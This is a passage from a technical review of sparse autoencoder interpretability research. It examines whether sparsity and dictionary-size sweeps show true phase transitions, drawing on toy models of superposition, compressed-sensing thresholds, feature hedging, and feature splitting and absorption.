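The horizontal axis, k divided by the number of features present, runs from 0.5 to 2 at every size. Interference also stays the same. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so s features of unit strength produce interference with variance of about s/d, which is 1/16 in all three columns. Each feature appears in one input out of 64, so a given number of inputs provides the same number of examples per feature at every size.

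That may still be too little training for the larger systems. Zhao describes a theory of in-context learning where some quantities grow in proportion to the dimension and another as its square. Doubling the training time at each size would show whether the results have settled.

The susceptibility should include the factor M, the number of latents. Suppose each latent is monosemantic with probability q. If the latents are independent, the share that are monosemantic has a variance of q(1 − q)/M between seeds, so M times the variance is at most 0.25 at every size. If all the latents switch together, the variance is q(1 − q), and the product doubles whenever M doubles. How the product's peak changes with M therefore indicates whether latents switch as a group. An estimated variance is typically off by about 20% with 50 seeds and 70% with five, so a few seeds per setting are not enough.

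Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so researchers can't hold the ratios fixed. They could compare models of different widths from one family and scale M and k with the width, but wider models may also learn more features or different ones. If the change got sharper with width, that would suggest a phase transition, but a change that didn't sharpen wouldn't rule one out, because the ratios might have shifted.

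Hysteresis is easier to test on a real model because the test needs only one system size. The researcher trains an SAE at a low k, raises k in small steps while continuing to train, and then lowers it the same way. If the dictionaries at the same k differ between the two directions, and longer training doesn't close the gap, more than one stable solution exists at that k. The researcher should count dead latents at each step, since a latent that dies at one setting may stay dead at the next and create a gap without any transition.

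## Superposition and sparse recovery: where theory predicts sharp thresholds

The grokking studies had to infer a transition from the behaviour of trained networks. For two simpler problems, both close to what SAEs do, researchers can calculate where an abrupt change should occur and then check whether it does.

### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a small network that compresses n features into m numbers and then tries to rebuild them. If f is the list of feature values and h is the compressed version,

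h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance. Each feature is present with probability p, and its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 when present and is zero otherwise.

The smallest interesting case has two features, with importance 1 and I, and one hidden dimension. Elhage and colleagues compared three solutions: W = [1, 0] stores only the first feature, W = [0, 1] stores only the second, and W = [1, −1] stores both, the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one.

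The losses are short calculations. A network that drops a feature does best to guess its average value, p/2, so its error is the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. A network that stores both makes errors only when both are present. Each output is then too low by the smaller of the two values, and the average square of that amount is 1/6. The losses are therefore:

- first feature only: I(p/3 − p²/4)
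- second feature only: p/3 − p²/4
- both features: (1 + I)p²/6

If the second feature is half as important as the first, the losses are:

| p | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.057 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 | 0.047 | 0.093 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.104 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.160 |

Storing both features is best when they are rare, because they are seldom active together. The curves for "both" and "first only" cross at p = 4I/(5I + 2), which is 0.44 here. Every curve is smooth, but the best of the three solutions changes abruptly at the crossing, where the second weight jumps from −1 to 0. The lowest loss is continuous there because the two curves meet, but its slope drops from 0.22 to 0.06. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change.

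A sweep that records only the loss would therefore show a slight bend at the point where the stored features change completely, and the same could happen in an SAE sweep. Comparing losses in this way also gives a formula for when feature absorption lowers the loss.

Varying the importance, I, adds a second boundary. If p is above 4/7, storing both features is never the best of the three options, and the best choice switches from storing only the first feature to storing only the second as I passes 1. For rarer features, storing both is best for a range of importances around 1. At p = 0.16, that range is 0.1 to 10.

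### Calculated and trained diagrams

Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each point on a grid of p and I, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. The resulting diagram showed the same kind of abrupt change as the calculated one. They repeated the comparison with three features in two dimensions, considering four possible solutions, and concluded that the phase change was real there too.

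The trained diagram shows averages, so we cannot tell from it whether individual networks near a boundary fall into two groups, one that stores both features and one that stores a single feature.

The calculation also considers only a few fixed solutions, while a trained network can use any weights. At the crossing in the example above, "both" and "first only" each have a loss of 0.0494. The weights W = [1, −0.7], with a bias of 0.15 on the second output, have a lower loss of 0.0486. The real optimum could therefore make a smaller jump than the one from −1 to 0, or change continuously. A crossing proves a jump only if no solution between the two has a lower loss, which researchers could check by minimising the loss over all weights at closely spaced values of p.

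Where the curves cross depends on similar details. In Shi and colleagues' simpler version, features are either 0 or 1. Storing one feature and guessing 0 for the other gives a loss of p, while storing both gives 2p², so the curves cross at p = 1/2. Shi and colleagues point out that guessing the average is better than guessing 0. This reduces the first loss to p(1 − p) and moves the crossing to p = 1/3.

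Training time can also distort the diagram. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a rerun of the toy model with 20 hidden dimensions and three seeds per setting. Some networks seemed to use superposition even though they had room to store every feature separately. The features were so rare that they appeared in few training batches, and the networks had not finished learning them.

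### The same model with thousands of features

With many features, the toy model has a different kind of transition. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) gave it 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present on average, and varied the width m. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though they were statistically identical. Some were represented by a direction of substantial length, while the rest had directions of almost zero length. As the width grew, more features became represented, until all of them were.

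The order parameter is the fraction of features that are represented. It rises continuously and reaches 1 at a critical width, so the curve has a kink but no jump. Each feature is either represented or not, but only a few are added at a time, so the fraction changes gradually. Guo and colleagues note that the kink is strictly sharp only in the limit of large systems.

The critical width comes from comparing the loss from leaving a feature out with the loss from representing it. The first is the same at any width, while the second falls as the width grows, because the feature's direction overlaps less with the others. The two losses become similar when the width m is proportional to E ln(n/E), where E is the average number of features present. For E = 50 and n = 10,000, this expression equals 265, and the critical width is 265 times a constant of order 1. When Guo and colleagues varied E and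 rescaled the width by this expression, the critical points lined up.

### Recovering a sparse signal

The same expression appears in compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. Suppose the signal x has n entries, only k of them nonzero, and we observe m < n measurements, y = Ax. Infinitely many signals fit these measurements. L1 minimisation selects the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse.

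Two ratios determine whether this recovers x:

δ = m/n, the number of measurements per entry

ρ = k/m, the number of nonzero entries per measurement

Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, describe a curve that divides the (δ, ρ) plane. If A has random Gaussian entries and n grows while δ and ρ stay fixed, the probability of exact recovery goes to 1 below the curve and 0 above it. According to *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009), the curve is close to ρ = 1/(2 ln(1/δ)) when δ is small. Recovery then needs about 2k ln(n/m) measurements, which depends mainly on k and only weakly on n.

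*Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) explains the threshold geometrically. L1 minimisation fails if x can change without altering the measurements or increasing the sum of absolute values. The changes that leave the measurements unaltered form a flat space with n − m dimensions. The changes that do not increase the sum form a cone, which in high dimensions behaves almost like a flat space with some number of dimensions s. Two randomly oriented flat spaces share a direction only if their dimensions add up to more than n. In three dimensions, two planes through a point share a line, but a plane and a random line through that point share only the point. Recovery therefore fails when n − m + s exceeds n, that is, when m is less than s.

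### How the boundary gets sharper

For a finite signal, the success rate falls smoothly from 1 to 0 across the boundary. Donoho and Tanner measured this in 2.9 million recovery problems with n = 200, 400 and 1,600. At fixed δ, the range of ρ over which the rate fell shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so it should be about 2.8 times narrower at n = 1,600 than at n = 200.

The boundary was in nearly the same place for eight other kinds of matrix, including ones with only 0s and 1s. Statistical tests detected differences from the bell-curve case, but the differences shrank as n grew.

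Amelunxen and colleagues prove that failure turns to success over a range of roughly √n measurements, which becomes a smaller share of n as n grows. Their proof guarantees that the success rate rises from at most 5% to at least 95% between 5.9√n measurements below the threshold and 5.9√n above it. This bound is loose for small n. At n = 100 it allows 59 measurements each way, which covers almost the whole range, yet the transition was clearly visible at that size in their experiments. At n = 10,000 the bound is about 6% of n each way.

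*The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* (2010) finds that when measurements contain noise, the reconstruction's sensitivity to that noise has a phase transition along the same curve as exact recovery. This sensitivity is a continuous measure. Exact recovery is a pass-or-fail criterion, so it could make a gradual change look like a jump, as exact match did for language models.

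This is much stronger evidence than a steep plot from a sweep, because the theory predicts both where the boundary is and how its width depends on size, and experiments at several sizes match these predictions.

### What changes in an SAE sweep

An SAE also has to find a sparse list of numbers that reconstructs a shorter vector. In these terms, m is the dimension of the activation vector, A is the decoder and n is the dictionary size. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) trained SAEs on a small Pythia model with m = 512, n = 4,096 and k = 64, so δ and ρ are both 1/8. For random matrices with δ = 1/8, the boundary is near ρ = 0.20, or about 104 nonzero entries. L1 minimisation would therefore succeed if the decoder were a random matrix and each activation vector had exactly 64 active directions.

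In compressed sensing, k is a property of the signal, but in a sweep of TopK SAEs it is only the number of latents the SAE can use. The activations stay the same throughout the sweep, so changing k does not make the underlying recovery problem harder or easier. It therefore does not follow that the SAE should break down at k = 104.

The solver also differs, because L1 minimisation runs an optimisation for each input, while an SAE encoder multiplies by a matrix once and applies a threshold. Shi and colleagues explain that one linear map needs a width nearly proportional to k² to read back every combination of k features, whereas sparse optimisation can succeed with a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. Mendoza-Smith found that part of the reconstruction error in his SAEs came from the one-step encoder rather than the dictionary.

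*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-step ReLU readout with a known dictionary. Features are either 0 or 1, and the readout succeeds if it identifies exactly which ones are present. For suitable dictionaries, it succeeds on most random inputs if the number of features present is well below m/ln n. Success on every combination of features limits that number to about √m.

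When all of a dictionary's directions overlap by the same amount, the exact limit for every combination can be calculated. With 50 such directions in 25 dimensions, the limit is three features. A typical combination is easier than the worst one, and in one illustration the readout correctly identifies six features.

Like exact match, this criterion can make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose 4,096 features have random directions in 512 dimensions, and a reading is wrong if interference exceeds 1/2. By a rough normal approximation, all 4,096 readings are correct about 88% of the time with eight features present, and almost never with 16. But the share of correct individual readings falls only from 99.997% to 99.8%. Average scores for single latents could therefore change smoothly even where the chance of recovering the whole pattern drops sharply.

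The proved guarantee is far more conservative than this estimate. For the same sizes and a 95% chance of success, it covers fewer than two active features on average, even for the most evenly spread dictionary. An SAE with 64 active latents does not meet the guarantee, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't work.

### When an SAE can find the features

An SAE also has to learn the dictionary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE with the lowest possible reconstruction error can still get the features wrong. In one example with three features, the last two point in opposite directions and mostly cancel. The three true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first. In another example, two features disappear completely.

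Neither problem occurs when only one feature is present. Cui and colleagues prove that, in the limit of extremely rare features, an SAE that uses the true feature directions minimises the reconstruction error and recovers the features. They do not identify a level of sparsity where recovery suddenly begins. If three overlapping features are each present independently with probability p, the chance that two or more are present is 3p² − 2p³, which rises smoothly from 0.03% at p = 0.01 to 2.8% at p = 0.1.

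The proof also assumes that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can meet this condition, so a 512-dimensional activation vector could hold at most 1,024 features, a quarter of the number of latents in Mendoza-Smith's SAEs.

Cui and colleagues further claim that the solution is unique when there are as many latents as features, but a simple case contradicts this for ReLU SAEs. Suppose four features point up, down, left and right in a plane. Four latents that match these features reconstruct every input perfectly, but so do four latents that point along the diagonals. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, but a sparsity penalty distinguishes them because the diagonal dictionary needs two active latents to represent a single feature.

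*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) covers SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights. It proves that, for very rare features, the loss is close to its minimum if and only if the SAE perfectly reconstructs each feature when it appears alone. The diagonal dictionary also meets this condition, so the condition guarantees good reconstruction but not correct features.

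Mendoza-Smith's theorem instead gives conditions under which, without noise, only one combination of k latents can produce a given activation vector. The theorem takes the decoder as given, so a decoder with the wrong directions could meet these conditions. He did not check the conditions for his trained SAEs because doing so is computationally intractable. He chose k for good reconstruction and interpretability.

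Experiments with known features show how much harder the problem is when the dictionary is unknown. In *Complete or Sparse* (2026), a sparse method that learned its dictionary without labels reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true feature values when one feature was present at a time. It fell as more features were present at once.

Training may also miss the best dictionary. Tang and colleagues prove that the stall in their two-latent example can occur in larger dictionaries. In a synthetic test grid described later, the phases that theory predicted did not appear in the trained SAEs.

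## Sparsity sweeps: is there a correct number of active latents?

A sparsity sweep changes how many latents can be active, while the number of features in each input stays the same. If an SAE learns the right features only when these two numbers match, L0 has a correct value, and the dictionary should get worse above or below that value.

### A trade-off without a knee

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained ReLU SAEs on small language models with a range of sparsity penalties and plotted unexplained variance against L0. The trade-off was consistently smooth. They took the lack of a "bump" or "knee" as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts, but said that confirming this would take many more experiments.

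The inference would be sound if the dictionary stayed the same throughout the sweep, but an SAE learns a new dictionary at each setting, and that dictionary can partly make up for missing latents. Suppose instead that the dictionary is fixed, every input contains 11 features, and the SAE already has the correct direction for each. Raising L0 would then reduce the error at every step up to 11 and gain nothing beyond it, so the curve would have a knee at 11.

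### Five features and an L0 that is slightly too low

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value. Its smallest experiment uses artificial data with five features in perpendicular directions. Each feature is present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, f₀, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

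A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. BatchTopK sets only the average number of active latents, so the researchers could then lower L0 to 1.8. They started this training run from the correct directions, but each of the latents for the other four features picked up some of f₀. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, they picked up a negative amount of f₀. A poor starting point cannot explain this, since training moved away from the correct directions.

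A calculation with two features shows why. Suppose an SAE can use only one latent per input, and each feature has strength 1 when present. Feature 1 appears alone with probability P₁ and together with feature 2 with probability P₁₂. Latent 2 points along f₂, and latent 1 points along f₁ + εf₂, scaled to length 1. If latent 1 handles the inputs that contain both features, the expected error is

[P₁ε² + P₁₂(1 − ε)²] / (1 + ε²).

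The correct dictionary (ε = 0) has error P₁₂. Adding a little of f₂ raises the error on inputs with only feature 1 by an amount proportional to ε², but lowers it on inputs with both features by an amount proportional to ε, so a small amount of mixing always lowers the overall error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for TopK SAEs without biases, showing that if some inputs contain more than k features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error.

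The best ε is roughly P₁₂/P₁ when that ratio is small. For ratios of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the best ε is 0.01, 0.10 and 0.62. In this calculation, mixing grows gradually from zero as the SAE has to omit a feature more often.

### Feature hedging

The proof predicts positive mixing even for features that appear independently. But in the experiments, independent features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The difference is probably because the proof omits the decoder bias, a constant the decoder adds to every reconstruction.

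In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features, the second of which was present 20% of the time. The latent learned the first feature cleanly, and the bias learned the second with a strength of 0.2, the feature's average value. Once the bias supplies a missing feature's average, mixing that feature into the latent helps only if it appears more or less often than usual when the latent is active.

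Hedging happens when an SAE's dictionary is too small and the SAE mixes a feature that has no latent of its own into the latents for correlated features. When the feature without a latent could appear only alongside the latent's main feature, it made up about a quarter as much of the latent as the main feature did. Reconstruction error causes hedging, which is worse in small dictionaries. Feature absorption, by contrast, comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse as dictionaries grow.

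A higher sparsity penalty sometimes removes hedging. When the second feature was present 20% of the time with the first and 10% of the time without it, the latent mixed the two at λ = 0.001 but not at λ = 0.1. These values differ by a factor of 100, so the mixing could stop abruptly or fade gradually anywhere between them.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They then measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones, minus the shift along 64 random directions. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, hedging was far greater in small dictionaries and never reached zero, even with 65,536 latents. Between an L0 of about 5 and 200, hedging varied much less with L0 than with dictionary size, although BatchTopK SAEs showed somewhat more hedging at very low L0. This is only weak evidence against a correct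 L0, because the test is designed to detect features that have no latent, whereas an L0 that is too low also mixes features that have their own latents.

### Why the error curve hides the change

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built a larger model with 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. They trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. At 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5 every latent was affected.

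They then took the correct dictionary and allowed it only five active latents per input on average. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at L0 = 5. On a plot of error against L0, the correct dictionary would therefore look worse than one in which every latent is mixed.

The two-feature formula also explains why such a plot need not have a knee. The best mixture's error is 10% lower than the correct dictionary's if P₁₂ is a tenth of P₁, and 62% lower if the two are equal. Mixing therefore has little effect on the error close to the true L0, but the trained SAE compensates more for the missing latents farther away, so the plot bends gently where a fixed dictionary would produce a knee.

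Smooth error curves like those of Cunningham and colleagues therefore can't establish whether a correct L0 exists. Answering that requires a measure of the dictionary itself.

When L0 is too high, the correct dictionary can still reconstruct everything, but so can others, such as the diagonal dictionary described earlier, which needs two active latents to represent one feature. Training doesn't favor the correct dictionary over these others, but it doesn't push away from it either, which may be why so many latents were still correct at L0 = 18.

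### A jump, a kink or a smooth change

For the five-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a finer sweep from L0 = 1.7 to 2.0. The other latents contained more of f₀ as L0 moved farther below 2, as the calculation above would suggest. An SAE with an L0 of 1.8 has to omit at least a tenth of the active features, and that share shrinks steadily to zero at 2.0. If mixing is proportional to that share, the curve has a kink at the true L0 but no jump. The sweep stopped at 2.0, so it could not show whether there is a kink, which would require settings on both sides.

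Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents were so distorted that they hardly resembled the features, and the researchers did not analyse them further. If this model has a real jump, it could be in that range. Running several seeds at each L0 between 1.5 and 1.7 would show whether the distortion sets in suddenly.

How sharp the kink can be depends on the SAE design. In the 50-feature model, if the features were independent, the number present would vary between inputs with a standard deviation of about 2.8. BatchTopK selects latents across a whole batch, and for batches of 500 inputs, the standard deviation of the average number present per input would be only about 0.13. The kink could therefore be fairly sharp, and larger batches would make it sharper even if the number of features stayed the same. A researcher who changed batch size along with system size could mistake this for the sharpening expected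 at a phase transition.

A TopK SAE applies the same limit to every input. Under the same assumptions, the share of inputs with more than k features would be 81% at k = 8, 43% at k = 11, 11% at k = 14 and 1% at k = 17. The pressure to mix features would therefore fade gradually over this range, with no abrupt change at the true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately. They expect their results to carry over, but the location and sharpness of the change might differ.

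A good test would be to train BatchTopK SAEs at L0 values from 8 to 14 in steps of 0.25, with several seeds at each value, and compare how well a broken line and a smooth curve fit the results. Repeating the test with 100 and 200 features, with the ratios held constant, would show whether the bend gets sharper.

### Finding the right L0 without known features

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose two scores that use only the SAE and its inputs. One, the decoder projection score, starts by subtracting the decoder bias from each input in a batch and taking the dot product with every latent's decoder direction. All these values are sorted from largest to smallest, and the score is the value at position n times the number of inputs, where n is far larger than any plausible L0. That far down the list, most latents have nothing to do with the input,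 so the score should be close to zero. It is higher if latents contain components of many other features.

The other score, the main measure in the 2026 version of the paper, is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. If a latent contains a small amount ε of a feature that has its own latent, the similarity between those two latents is about ε. The score therefore rises in proportion to the mixing, so a kink in the mixing should produce a kink in the score.

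Across five seeds of the 50-feature model, the cosine score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was nearly flat just above 11 and rose as L0 fell below it. This shape fits a kink at 11 better than a smooth valley, but the researchers identified the shape from a plot and did not compare fitted curves.

The results for language models are less clear. For SAEs on layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, the decoder projection score had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, the score rose steeply at low L0, but its minimum lay somewhere in a long, shallow stretch at higher L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore used the "elbow", the point just before the steep rise. In both models the elbow was at an L0 of around 200.

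SAEs near the elbow also did best at sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a concept. The test covers more than 100 tasks, and the researchers trained three seeds at each L0. This evidence is independent because sparse probing, unlike the projection score, uses labelled concepts. The result supports the claim that a very low L0 harms the dictionary, but the peak in probing performance could equally be a smooth optimum.

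The elbow is hard to define. The curve y = 1/x has no special point, but it seems to have an elbow near x = 10 when plotted from 1 to 100, and near x = 32 when plotted from 1 to 1,000. The choice of n matters too. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the score for BatchTopK SAEs was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250 for every n tested, but for JumpReLU SAEs it had a clear minimum there only when n was 16,000.

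Another result from that layer suggests that no single L0 suits the whole dictionary. At an L0 of 750, the projections near zero clustered even more tightly than at 200, a sign of less mixing, but a second group of projections appeared at high values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. If so, the averaged score would have a broad minimum even if individual latents change abruptly.

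The right L0 also depends on dictionary size. When the researchers trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the cosine score was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features active in an input. Even at that L0, the latents contained some of the features that had no latent of their own. If this carries over to language models, a correct L0 found for one dictionary size does not transfer directly to another, even on the same network.

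*SynthSAEBench* tests SAEs that are too small for their data, using a larger artificial model. The data have 16,384 features, of which 34 are present on average, but the SAEs have only 4,096 latents. As L0 rises from 15 to 45, a typical latent activates on more of the inputs that contain its feature (higher recall), but a smaller share of its activations are correct (lower precision). No setting recovers the features fully. The best SAE design reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained with labels. The best L0 for F1 balances rising recall against falling precision, so F1 can peak without any phase transition.

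In practice, the choice of L0 still matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most SAEs in a public catalogue had an L0 below 100, and they recommend 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, above the 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues suggested. The evidence from projections and probing is a good reason to try higher values, but the minimum in Gemma is too shallow to treat 200 as a precise boundary.

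### Starting too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training, which resembles the hysteresis test described earlier. They trained SAEs on the 50-feature data while moving L0 steadily to 11 over 25,000 steps, then kept it there for 5,000 more. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

This looks like hysteresis, but it seems to occur in only one direction. A dictionary with mixed latents stayed mixed when L0 rose to the true value, but the correct dictionary began to mix as soon as L0 fell below it. At a typical first-order transition, both states can persist past the boundary.

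The final 5,000 steps may also have been too few for the mixed latents to recover. Training much longer at L0 = 11 would test this. Starting runs at L0 = 3, 5, 7 and 9, as well as 2, would show whether SAEs get stuck only below some threshold. Until these tests are run, starting with a high L0 and lowering it is safer than the reverse.

### When the axis makes the jump

In a JumpReLU sweep, the researcher varies λ, not L0. In the toy model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that L0 tends to "stick" near the true value over a wide range of λ.

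A simple model shows why. Suppose the penalty is λ for each active latent, and leaving out a feature of strength m adds m² to the error. The SAE should then keep the latent active only if m² is larger than λ. If the strengths follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and 11 features are present, L0 changes as follows:

| λ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
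| L0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 9.4 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

L0 stays constant while λ rises fivefold, then most of the latents switch off as λ goes from 0.8 to 1.2. A property that changes steadily with L0 therefore shows a plateau and then a steep drop when plotted against λ.

The plot against L0 can mislead too. If L0 jumped from 11 to 6 at some value of λ, there would be no points between 6 and 11, and a line drawn across the gap would look like gradual change. Plotting L0 against λ as well would show whether there are values of L0 that no λ produces. This check isn't possible when a sweep reports only target L0 values reached with an automatic controller like the one in *SynthSAEBench*.

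The plateau in L0, where a range of penalties leads to the same sparsity, could help identify the true L0 in real models, but only if most features have similar strengths. If the standard deviation of feature strengths in the simple model were 0.5 instead of 0.1, L0 would already have fallen to about 8 at λ = 0.5.

### Checking a jump on several axes

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) made a useful check of this kind in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study of how language models learn grammar. They trained BERT models, which predict hidden words in a sentence, with three seeds. At a consistent point in training, some attention heads (parts of the network that link words to one another) abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words. The loss dropped steeply at the same time, and grammar test scores started to rise soon afterwards.

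They located each break by finding the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f is the metric and Δ is a fixed interval. This is the change in slope around t. Smooth curves have such a point too, so the formula can locate a break but cannot show that there is one.

The horizontal axis was the number of training steps, so gradual learning could have looked abrupt if the network had taken larger steps for a while. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues replotted the curves against the overall size of the weights, their distance from the starting point, and the total distance they had travelled. The changes remained abrupt on all three axes. The distance travelled was approximate because the researchers added up straight lines between saved checkpoints, which misses any detours.

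They also replaced the pass-or-fail metrics with continuous ones. For the attention heads, they measured how much attention the correct word received instead of whether it received the most. For the grammar test, they used the relative probability of the correct sentence. The changes were still clear, so neither a scoring threshold nor a change in step size seems to have caused them.

A steep change can pass these checks without being a phase transition. Any continuous, strictly increasing curve becomes a straight line on a suitably rescaled axis, as happens when we plot the metric against itself. Only a true jump remains after every continuous rescaling of the axis, and a finite set of checkpoints cannot distinguish a jump from a very steep slope. The checks rule out specific explanations, so the best axes to try are those that could plausibly have caused the jump.

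The results of a sparsity sweep can be plotted against the sparsity penalty λ, L0 and reconstruction error, each on a linear and a logarithmic scale. If monosemanticity drops suddenly against λ but changes steadily against L0, the question is why L0 changes so sharply with λ. If it drops suddenly on every axis, the drop is more likely to reflect a change in the dictionary, and a finer grid around it is worth the compute.

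## Dictionary-size sweeps: feature splitting and absorption

In a dictionary-size sweep, each SAE has more latents than the one before. Some of the new latents represent concepts that the smaller dictionary left out. Others divide up a concept that already had a latent, which is called feature splitting.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) first reported feature splitting, in SAEs trained on a one-layer language model. Its dictionaries ranged from 512 latents to over 131,000. A small one had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A larger one had three, one each for digits in base64, letters in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text.

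### Finer features or composites

One reading is that the network itself uses the three finer features, and the small dictionary had no room for them. If so, larger dictionaries would come closer to the network's own features.

On the other reading, the pressure for sparsity creates latents that match nothing in the network. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) gives the example of a latent for red triangles. Suppose the network represents "red" and "triangle" as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. An SAE with a latent for each needs a total activation of 2 to reconstruct a red triangle. A single latent that points halfway between them needs only √2, or about 1.41, and L0, the number of active latents, falls from 2 to 1. An SAE with latents to spare therefore lowers its loss by learning the combined latent, even if the network has only the two simple features.

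Anthropic's researchers were cautious about the first reading. A later update in their Transformer Circuits Thread reported many interpretable features but no clear evidence that these were the "true features". It added that splitting made this less surprising.

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask sorted the latents of larger dictionaries into new and redundant ones. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, doubling the dictionary size each time, from 768 latents to 98,304. They then added each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE on its own to the 768-latent SAE and measured the change in reconstruction error. For 657 of these latents, the decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary, and 628 of them lowered the error. Of the other 879, 598 raised it, because the smaller SAE already represented what they added.

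Both kinds of latent clearly exist, but the boundary between them is not sharp. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 cut-off somewhat arbitrary, and 281 latents on the "redundant" side still lowered the error. The test also cannot identify composites. Adding a latent for red triangles to an SAE that already had "red" and "triangle" would raise its error, but so would adding a finer feature that the network really uses.

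### Counting splits

To measure splitting, researchers need a concept with known correct answers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, and then tested how well small groups of SAE latents could identify the letter. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

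A latent counts as a split if adding it to the group raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. In one SAE, the letter L had separate latents for lowercase and uppercase, and adding the second raised F1 by about 0.08. Each further latent added less than 0.01. For the letter N, every extra latent added less than 0.01.

Chanin and colleagues defend the cut-off with this example, which they consider typical. Any value between 0.01 and 0.05 separates the two cases well, they argue, and 0.03 is in the middle. That is a good defence for a single SAE if almost no gains fall inside the range. In a sweep, however, the gain for a letter could move through the range gradually, as in these invented numbers:

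| Latents in the dictionary | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 gain from a second latent | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| Splits with a cut-off of 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Splits with a cut-off of 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Splits with a cut-off of 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain rises by 0.004 at every step, but the standard count jumps from 0 to 1 between 8,000 and 16,000 latents, just as exact-match scoring created jumps in language-model scores. With the other two cut-offs, at the ends of the recommended range, the same letter counts as split either at every dictionary size or at none.

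An easy check is to compare the dictionary sizes at which the three cut-offs place a letter's split. If the letter splits abruptly, its gain rises from below 0.01 to above 0.05 in one step, and all three cut-offs give the same size. If the size changes with the cut-off, the gain is changing gradually.

### Counting absorption

In the earlier example of absorption, a latent for "short" replaces the general latent for words that begin with S. Chanin and colleagues found that the "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S. That is about a fifth of the general latent's similarity, but the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "begins with S" direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero made Gemma much less confident that "short" begins with S, but it had almost no effect when the researchers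 first removed the probe direction from the latent.

Their absorption rate measures how common such cases are. The researchers select words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents, including any splits, are active. For each word, they estimate how much setting each active latent to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter. They count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

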